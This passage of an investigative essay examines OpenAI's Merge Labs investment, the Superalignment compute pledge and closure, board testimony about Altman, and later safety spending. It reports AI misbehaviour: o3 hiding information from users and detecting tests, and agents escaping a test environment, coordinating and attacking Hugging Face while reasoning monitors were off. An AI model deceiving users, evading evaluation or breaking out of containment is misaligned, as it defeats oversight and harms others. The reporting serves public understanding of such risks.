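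The licence doesn't give Merge much of a lead either. Butterfly Network had already agreed in 2023 to develop an implanted whole-brain interface with Forest Neurotech, for $20 million in milestone payments, and it remains free to supply Merge's rivals. By October 2026 it had a deal with one rival, Bridge Neurotech, whose founder also co-founded Forest. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge wants to read the brain through the skull with a wearable device and was recruiting healthy adults for its first human study. Bridge had raised $13.5 million, about a twentieth of Merge's total.

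Electrodes are well ahead of ultrasound in practical use. Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and can no longer speak clearly. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he now talks through an implant that turns his brain signals into words with 99% accuracy. He has used it for two years without researchers present and works full time. However, Bridge's founder estimates that only about a hundred people have received implanted interfaces.

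Harrell's implant gives him back an ability that most people have. Norman argues that no sharp line separates this from enhancement, because the technology that restores a lost function can eventually create a new one. Hearing aids are a fair parallel, since the same microphones and amplifiers could let someone with normal hearing follow a conversation across the street. But neither better hearing nor getting ChatGPT's answers a few seconds sooner would make that person smarter. To do that, an interface would have to improve memory or reasoning, which neither Harrell's implant nor the ultrasound experiments tried to do. As far as interfaces go, Altman's December 2026 remark that people will get smarter is therefore a hope about technology that nobody has demonstrated.

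### Who approved the deal?

Altman runs OpenAI, one of the buyers of Merge's shares, and he also helped to found Merge. OpenAI's announcement acknowledges this only by listing him among the founders "in a personal capacity". The phrase means that he was not representing OpenAI at Merge, but the conflict of interest comes from his personal involvement.

It is unclear whether Altman stands to gain money from Merge. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that he would not invest in it, while Arbiterz's *Sam Altman’s Private Investments Spark Conflict of Interest Concerns* lists it among the companies in which he has a stake. Both could be right, since founders usually receive shares without paying for them. Arbiterz also reports that he owns no shares in OpenAI. If he does own part of Merge, he would profit if its value rose, while OpenAI's shareholders would bear any loss on OpenAI's investment.

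OpenAI's directors had reason to be careful. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 felt they knew too little about his investments to judge what he might gain from OpenAI's deals. In March 2024 OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. According to Business Today, the new board also set up an audit committee, but OpenAI never published the details of its safeguards.

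A company making a deal like this would normally want its chief executive to stay out of the decision, directors with no interest in the other business to vote on it, and someone independent to check the price. OpenAI may have done all of this, but it did not state in its announcement who approved the investment or whether Altman took part.

Altman asked OpenAI to lead an investment of roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he is one of the largest investors, and OpenAI refused, according to the WSJ reporting summarized in Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026). This is some evidence that people at OpenAI can say no to him. But OpenAI signed an agreement giving it the right to buy electricity from Helion, and Helion has used that agreement to attract other investors.

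The same thing could happen with Merge, because an investment from the best-known AI company may persuade others to pay more. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman as part of an investigation into whether executives use a nonprofit's money to raise the value of companies in which they have an interest. GeekWire reports that the letter cites Helion. Bain Capital risked its own money on Merge, which offers some reassurance about the price, but it and the other investors may have counted on OpenAI's support when they valued the company.

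### A bet on the merge or on a product?

The name Merge Labs recalls Altman's essay, which mentioned electrodes in the brain as one way to merge. The company describes its long-term mission as bridging "biological and artificial intelligence", which is close to what he meant by a merge. Altman's personal role is better evidence of what he believes than OpenAI's investment is of what OpenAI believes. For at least three years before Merge launched, he had been telling Core Memory's reporter about his search for an interface worn outside the head.

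OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to invest. It reaches most of its customers through phones and computers that other companies make, and a direct link to the brain would give it another way to reach them. Bowden presents the deal as part of Altman's rivalry with Musk, whose company Neuralink leads the field. Bain Capital and Newell invested in the same round, and their decisions can be explained without a theory about competing species.

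The merge idea also has a business case. Bloomberg describes investors who expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains to use it. If they are right, every advance in AI enlarges the market for brain interfaces. OpenAI would then be selling the technology that puts pressure on people to augment their brains, while owning part of a company that sells a way to cope with that pressure.

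OpenAI's investment in Merge is harder to explain by the prospect of sales. Blania expects the work to take many years, and the *Nature* article summarised by Il Sole 24 Ore gives a timescale of decades. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, so it has little to gain from a product that may not exist until the 2040s. However, investors often make small investments in distant technologies, and this one was small for OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had paid for Merge's entire funding round, its $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres would be about 2,600 times that amount.

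That ratio exaggerates the difference in priorities, because a laboratory with about two dozen employees could not have usefully spent $100 billion. But OpenAI could have backed several rival approaches, as a company would if it thought humanity's survival depended on one of them working.

The timing also fits badly with the idea of a merge as protection. OpenAI expects AI to set the pace of AI research within a few years, long before Merge's technology is likely to reach the public. AI might shorten the wait by speeding up neuroscience, and OpenAI has offered to help Merge with that. But the powerful AI would still come first, and people would have to live with it safely before they could merge.

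## What happened to the Superalignment team?

If superintelligence arrives long before brain interfaces do, people will have to rely on alignment first. OpenAI made its best-known promise about alignment on 5 July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had already secured. In May 2024, both leaders resigned and OpenAI closed the team. People who knew the team's work told reporters that it had never received anything close to the promised compute.

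### An AI to align other AIs

Developers align chatbots largely by asking people to rate answers and training the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever argued that people will not be able to judge the work of systems much smarter than themselves, so the method will fail for superintelligence. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and they admitted that OpenAI had no way to control it.

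Their plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work and align superintelligence step by step. They would have to align this automated researcher first, which they divided into three tasks:

1. Train it on work that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping them to judge it.
2. Check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's inner workings.
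3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

An airport does something like the last of these when it sends an inspector through security with a fake bomb.

An obvious difficulty with the plan was that it gave an AI the job of making AI trustworthy. Aiming for a human-level researcher partly addressed this, since people could still follow most of its work. But any mistake they missed could carry over into the methods for aligning the next, smarter system. Leike and Sutskever did set themselves a demanding standard, as they would count the problem as solved only if their evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

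This would take a lot of compute. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Most of OpenAI's existing alignment team joined him.

### Can a weak model teach a strong one?

The team published its best-known result in December 2023. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) tested whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full ability of a much stronger model. Nobody had a superhuman model to supervise, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superintelligence.

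They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label a new set of examples, which it did with many mistakes. Then they trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

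share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the questions right, and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct labels. If the large model gets 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. A large model that copied all the small one's mistakes would also get 60%, recovering none of the gap.

The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Rewarding GPT-4 during training for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels, raised the share to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, although a chain of increasingly large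 models, each teaching the next, did better than having a small model teach a much larger one directly.

The third task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, and the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This was the worst result and the most relevant, because developers use such predictions to align chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual methods would probably work badly on superhuman models without further research.

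The researchers explain that a student can outdo its teacher because a large model has already learned a great deal from its first round of training, so the teacher only has to show it which task to do. Similarly, a tourist who speaks no Japanese can get an excellent translation from a bilingual friend just by making it clear that he wants one.

The researchers acknowledged two weaknesses in the comparison. GPT-4 had read billions of words by people who could answer such questions, whereas no text shows a model how to answer at a superhuman level. A future model might also be so good at predicting human judgements that it learned to repeat people's errors even when it could have answered correctly. Something similar happened in the experiments. When the gap between the two models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it picked up its supervisor's mistakes. *The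 Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, supports this finding. It concludes that a good result requires a fairly accurate supervisor and that the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

The project gave researchers a way to use existing models to study how to supervise superintelligence, which is a real achievement for a team's first six months. The strong model had no aims of its own and no reason to resist, so the project did not show that a weak model can control a strong one, although some press reports said it did.

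### What did 20% mean?

At the top of its announcement, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same share "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It also said it expected many teams to contribute. On a strict reading, OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem, not to the Superalignment team, although most readers took the two to be the same.

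The words "to date" limit the pledge to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding any it secured later. This limit matters because the industry keeps buying more chips. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include future purchases. "Secured" is also vague, since a company may have ordered chips that it will not receive for another year.

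The schedule was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the amount. It might mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

The differences are large. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips by July 2023. A chip-year is one chip running for one year. In the last row, OpenAI doubles its chips every year and gives a fifth of all of them to alignment.

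| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% a year, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of a total that doubles yearly | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

Under the most generous reading, the team would get fifteen times as much computing power as under the least generous ones. In its first and only year, it could have expected anywhere from one chip to twenty. With more care, OpenAI would have settled which reading it meant before making the announcement, and the team would have asked for that in writing.

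### How much compute did the team get?

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. The team got its compute from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute. These people said the company's leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests, although the team's compute was nowhere near 20%. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, usually told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

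All of them spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" (*The New Yorker*, April 2026). They spoke to more than a hundred people with knowledge of Altman, and to Altman many times. Mowshowitz quotes their main findings on the team in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it had between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

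The figure of 1% to 2% is a share of the company's compute, while the pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. For 1% to 2% of the new total to equal 20% of the old one, OpenAI would have needed between ten and twenty times as many chips within ten months. Even to equal 5% of the old total, it would have needed between two and a half and five times as many.

Only the most delayed schedule fits the reported share, since it starts with 1% or 2% a year. OpenAI could in principle say that it was keeping its promise and had not yet reached the fourth year. But Farrow and Marantz report that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. It would be strange to say this if the company still intended to keep its promise.

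The reporters also write that before making the promise, Altman had talked about endowing a prize for alignment research, but in the spring of 2023 he stopped mentioning it and argued for a team inside OpenAI instead. Leike told them that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". Leike left on bad terms, and his remark is better evidence of the promise's effect than of Altman's intention. The reporters estimate that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, and the offer gave researchers who cared about safety good reason to stay at OpenAI or join it.

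### The board's case against Altman

Sutskever was also on OpenAI's board, and in November 2023 he voted to dismiss Altman. The directors said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples, and many people guessed that Sutskever had seen something frightening in the lab. "What did Ilya see?" became a catchphrase among AI researchers (Fortune, 2024).

Sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit has since given a fuller and less dramatic answer. However, Musk runs a competing AI business, and his lawyers used cross-examination to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The judge warned the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reports. The jury ruled only on Musk's late filing, so it did not decide who was telling the truth about 2023. Musk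 plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to Fortune (2026). Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that he had also written that this conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI". Around the same time, he told three directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an article from *The Atlantic*.

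Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports his testimony that he had been thinking about these concerns for about a year before the vote. They therefore date from late 2022, before the Superalignment team existed, so the team's lack of compute may have added to his distrust but cannot have started it.

Helen Toner, another director who voted to remove Altman, testified that there was "no one single cause". Fortune quotes her describing a pattern in his honesty and candour and in his resistance to the board's oversight. Several of the incidents that troubled the directors did involve safety procedures. Microsoft had made an early version of ChatGPT available in India before finishing a mandatory safety review. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning this. Tasha McCauley, also a director, heard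 about it only because an employee took her aside as she left the meeting.

Murati described a similar problem under oath. Altman once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. They had not, and when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). She also complained that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Murati is a valuable witness because she worked with Altman every day. But by Kahn's account, she was also one of the executives who turned down the Superalignment team's requests for compute, so Altman was not the only person responsible for the broken pledge.

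McCauley testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, and that directors worried about undisclosed conflicts of interest. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports her view that he was not open enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. Her view probably best explains how his dismissal related to safety. The nonprofit board could restrain the chief executive only if it knew what the company was doing, so a director who found that Altman had withheld the result of a safety review had reason to worry even if the model was harmless.

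Fortune (2023) reported just after the dismissal that Sutskever had also clashed with Altman over how quickly to commercialise AI products and what to do about potential public harm. Farrow and Marantz found a long series of small deceptions, some about trivial things such as how good Altman was at table tennis, but Farrow told WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the evidence did not contain "a bright line smoking gun".

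### Altman's side, and his return

Altman does not accept that he is dishonest. On a tense call after his dismissal, the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call told *The New Yorker* that he replied "I can't change my personality", which Altman says he does not recall. Farrow took a milder view of him than many of his sources did. He told WNYC that he did not see Altman as especially Machiavellian, and that Altman talked about being a people pleaser and the problems this had caused him. Altman also argues that his views changed as circumstances did. Farrow also found that rivals had spread damaging stories about Altman's private life for which Farrow could find no evidence, so not everything people in the industry repeat about him should be believed.

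The directors made it easy for Altman to come back by explaining themselves so poorly that staff and investors had little to weigh against his version of events, and most employees threatened to leave. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter demanding Altman's return. He testified in 2026 that he did it to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune reports. Leike's name was not on the letter, according to Fast Company Middle East.

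Altman's return came with a promise to investigate what had happened. In Mowshowitz's reading of the *New Yorker* article, the inquiry focused mainly on possible crimes and did little to examine the broader question of honesty. OpenAI released no written report, and many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz that this shocked them. The public therefore never learned whether an independent investigator thought the directors' complaints about safety reviews were justified.

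After the failed dismissal, Sutskever lost his seat on the board and never returned to work at OpenAI, although he remained an employee for another six months. According to some reports, he led the Superalignment team from home, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work. They thought he was the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Five of them said the team's shortage of compute got worse after November, and another said it had troubled the team from the start. The failed dismissal therefore seems to have made an existing shortage worse.

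### The resignations

Leike was still at OpenAI in February 2024, when a newspaper revealed that Altman wanted to raise five to seven trillion dollars for a new chip venture. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Farrow and Marantz report that Leike messaged him to ask him not to give the false impression that anyone had approved the project.

On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced he was leaving. In a warm farewell, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati, according to Fortune (2024). That is hard to reconcile with the argument in a memo that Altman's conduct was an obstacle to safe AGI.

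One possible explanation is the exit agreement that OpenAI required departing employees to sign, which allowed the company to take back their vested shares if they criticised it in public. Altman said he had not known about this clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. He called it embarrassing and promised to remove it. Nobody has shown that the clause influenced Sutskever, who may have wanted to leave on good terms. He testified in 2025 that he left because he had "a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He then founded a rival laboratory, Safe Superintelligence. At the trial he said his former team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports.

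Leike was much blunter. CNN (2024) reports that on 17 May, the day after he left, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" for some time and had "reached a breaking point". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His account agrees with those of colleagues who spoke anonymously, and he risked more than they did by using his name.

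At least six other safety researchers from various teams had left in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever, blamed the pursuit of profit. According to Fortune, he told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever wanted to spend significant resources on safety and that "people interested in profits like Sam Altman didn't". Hinton did not work at OpenAI, so this is an informed opinion rather than a first-hand account.

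### Is safety work better spread out?

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and set out a different approach, which called for "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". In practice this meant putting more effort into testing the models OpenAI was building and less into theories about how to make much later models safe.

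There is a reasonable case for placing alignment researchers within other teams. Researchers who work alongside the people training a model learn sooner how it behaves and can fix problems before release. A separate team can also become isolated. Superalignment depended on one senior patron and lost its influence when he lost his. OpenAI had said from the beginning that it expected many teams to contribute to alignment.

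When alignment work is spread across many groups, long-term research has to compete with the next launch. On a separate team with its own compute, a researcher who wants to spend a year on ways to supervise systems that nobody has built yet needs to convince only colleagues who share her interest. Weak-to-strong generalization came out of such a team. In a product group, she would have to explain to a manager with a release date why the chips should not go to something customers will use soon. Outsiders also have a harder time telling how much a company spends on alignment when the people doing it are scattered over a dozen groups and do other work as well.

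OpenAI's researchers say that alignment work there did not end in 2024. In 2026 one of them, who writes as roon, said that the alignment team still existed and was among the company's largest and "most compute rich" research programmes. In his experience, OpenAI closes teams more often because of the people on them than because it no longer wants the work. He said that current projects included looking for deceptive behaviour and supervising the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and that they were no more or less relevant to extinction than the original team's.

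Mowshowitz, who reproduces these remarks in *OpenAI #16*, accepts that the work exists and is worth doing. But he objects that it mostly improves present-day models, in the hope that the same methods will carry over to superintelligence. He doubts that they will, and is willing to say the same of the original Superalignment team's methods. This disagreement is sharper than the one about how OpenAI organises the work. If roon is right that the research carried on, OpenAI lost some good people and a public commitment when it closed the team, but did not abandon the field.

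OpenAI's best defence of the closure is that scattered teams do better safety work, but this does not excuse it from its pledge, because it could still give those teams the 20% of its compute that it promised. Altman and Brockman did not say in their reply to Leike what would happen to that compute.

### Did anyone blame the merge?

In their reported explanations, the people closest to these events did not mention Altman's hope that humans and machines will merge, or any wish to see AI replace humanity. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Murati complained about Altman's honesty, while Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities and his team's limited access to compute. The judge's instructions may have kept these subjects out of the courtroom, but they did not apply to Sutskever's memo, Leike's posts or the interviews for *The New Yorker*.

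People at OpenAI did fall out over a different kind of merger. The charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safer rival and start helping it, which became known inside the company as the merge-and-assist clause. During the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, put the clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to protect it. According to Farrow and Marantz, Amodei discovered as the deal was closing that it contained a provision allowing Microsoft to block any merger. When Amodei confronted him, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made a colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman does not remember this. Amodei left the next year and co-founded Anthropic.

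The episode resembles the story of the 20%. In both, Altman or OpenAI made a promise that mattered a great deal to researchers worried about safety, then backed away from it when it conflicted with a commercial interest. Farrow offers a personal explanation, that Altman "very often wants what you want in this moment". A simpler one is that chips were scarce and products paid for them. Both could be true, and neither depends on Altman's view of humanity's future.

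Anyone who seriously expected to connect their own brain to a superintelligence would have had a stronger reason than most to give Leike's team chips, because merging with a misaligned machine would be a disaster for the person. Still, someone who expected people to join with superintelligence might worry less about controlling it, and so might give less to a team whose whole purpose was control.

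## What has OpenAI put into safety since 2024?

Since closing the Superalignment team, OpenAI has closed two more teams with a safety role. It has also set up a committee that can stop a release, funded research outside the company and trained models that cheated less often than its rivals' in a recent outside test. Its nonprofit parent has promised billions of dollars for curing disease and making AI safer, but had paid out only a small part of that by late 2026. OpenAI does not publish its total spending on safety.

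### Two more teams close

The AGI Readiness team studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Fortune (2024) reports that its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and announced that OpenAI was closing the team and moving its staff to other groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* quotes him as saying that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that it was a separate question whether the company was on track to be ready in time. His criticism was much milder than Leike's parting complaint, since he saw the same gap at every frontier lab.

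By August 2024, before he left, OpenAI had lost around half of its safety-focused staff within a few months, according to Fortune.

The Mission Alignment team had the broader and less technical job of promoting OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and was making Achiam "chief futurist". *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) presents the change as part of an effort to build safety and mission work into research and product groups. Altman and Brockman had defended the end of the Superalignment team in a similar way.

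The two closed teams had the job of asking whether OpenAI as a whole was ready for AGI and true to its mission. Their former members can still raise such questions in their new teams, but it may no longer be anyone's main job. Neither team did much technical alignment research, so the closures don't show that OpenAI cut that work.

Farrow and Marantz also noticed a change in the tax forms on which OpenAI's nonprofit describes its most significant activities. Earlier descriptions mentioned safety, but the latest one did not. A tax form is a poor guide to a research budget, especially when nearly all the researchers work for the company rather than the nonprofit that files the form. At most, the omission suggests that the nonprofit no longer considered safety its own work.

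### A committee that can stop a release

On paper, however, the nonprofit has a great deal of power over safety. The Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, belongs to the Foundation's board. Fortune (2025) reports that it had four members and could halt the release of any AI system it found unsafe. Kolter said that its concerns ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health.

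The committee owes part of its authority to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who won 20 concessions in return for letting OpenAI's 2025 restructuring go ahead. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, has checked what became of each one. One concession requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. Another gives the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders do not know which actions this right covers.

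Kolter testified during Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. His sworn testimony is good evidence that the committee has some effect, but the evidence would be better if OpenAI said which models it delayed, for how long and why.

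The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that anyone works for them full time, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, said in court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A committee without its own staff has to rely on the company to tell it about problems.

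That weakness mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI staff had seen agents from separate environments communicating as early as May. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation.

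The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, and later founded a nonprofit for alignment research. He will attend meetings of the company's board without a vote, making him the second director, after Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. He also advises the US government body that evaluates advanced AI, where he will take no part in model evaluations or anything involving OpenAI. He is well qualified to judge whether the company's technical explanations make sense, but he will presumably be part-time too.

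### Alignment research inside the company

OpenAI has continued to publish alignment research. In September 2025 it reported a joint study with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers trained models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. In tests, a model called o3 took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user, 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% of the time after it. The models also became better at detecting that they were being tested, which may account for some of the improvement.

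More recent work concerns the models that customers use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, is better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI credits changes at every stage of training, from how it chooses the initial training text to how it grades the model's later attempts at tasks. It is also extending its use of monitors, programs that watch other AI systems for signs of misalignment.

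OpenAI later acknowledged, however, that the monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on the tests in question during the attack on Hugging Face. The company had funded the research behind these monitors but left them off where they were most needed. Even an exact figure for research spending would not reveal a failure like this.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). In the same announcement, it disclosed further incidents of deceptive behaviour by its models. Outside researchers need this kind of information, and few companies volunteer it about their own products.

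### Money for outsiders

OpenAI also pays for safety research that it does not control. Its largest announced grant for alignment alone is $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, an international fund for independent research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that no single organisation can make AGI safe, and that some approaches are easier to pursue outside the leading laboratories. At OpenAI's late-2026 rate of sales, $7.5 million is about 80 minutes of revenue. It is a substantial sum for an academic field in which a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars can support a researcher for years.

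In April 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship to fund external researchers. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) compares it with a similar programme at Anthropic, which gives independent researchers money, mentoring and compute. Google, Microsoft and Meta also support outside research, so the fellowship mostly brings OpenAI into line with its competitors. OpenAI had earlier joined Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several philanthropists in a shared AI Safety Fund of over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

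Some other grants address harms that have little to do with superintelligence. In November 2026, OpenAI promised $2 million for research on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the researchers keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative findings.

### The Foundation's billions

The sums are far larger at the Foundation, which made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience". Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the resilience programme, explains the second cause in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He compares AI to electricity, which started fires and killed people until societies developed insulated wires, circuit breakers and building codes. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that he and his colleagues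 now see alignment as only part of the problem.

His programme covers four areas:

- defences against engineered pandemics
- cybersecurity for critical systems
- the safety of AI models themselves
- the effects of AI on young people

None of the four involves brain interfaces or human enhancement. Zaremba says the model safety work aims to "solidify humanity's control of the models we create", which is much closer to what Altman said in 2026 than to what he wrote in 2017.

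So far the Foundation has spent little compared with what it promised. The most complete figures come from *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an AI-written article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, and deserve some caution.

| Year | Promised or approved | Paid in grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No comparable pledge | About $7.6 million |
| 2025 | $25 billion over an unstated number of years | About $41 million |
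| 2026, first eight months | About $1 billion approved | Several hundred million dollars |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) supports the figure for 2025. Almost all of that year's money went to 208 American community organisations, for work such as training young people for technology jobs and supporting veterans' mental health. This work is not AI safety in the sense that Leike or Sutskever used the term.

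In March 2026 the Foundation pledged to give away $1 billion within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). The money has to cover medicine, jobs and community programmes as well as resilience. Zaremba later wrote that the resilience programme was finalising grants of more than $130 million, and model safety is one of that programme's four areas. The Foundation has not published a figure for model safety alone. It advertised for a "founding grantmaker" to build up the area (OpenAI Foundation, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*), so this work was still at an early stage.

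Not For Private Gain considers the pace too slow. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth roughly $200 billion, so $1 billion is 0.5% of it. US law requires private foundations to pay out 5% a year, which would be about $10 billion, though the rule does not apply here. The campaign finds the delay especially odd because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and if he is right, a grant for alignment research is more useful now than it will be in five years.

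The Foundation has a partial excuse. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and most of its wealth is in shares that are not yet publicly traded. Few experts can judge proposals for alignment research, and a new funder giving out $10 billion in a year would probably waste much of it. But the Foundation could have started hiring sooner, because it controls the company and the attorneys general require the company to provide the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

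### Why there is no single figure

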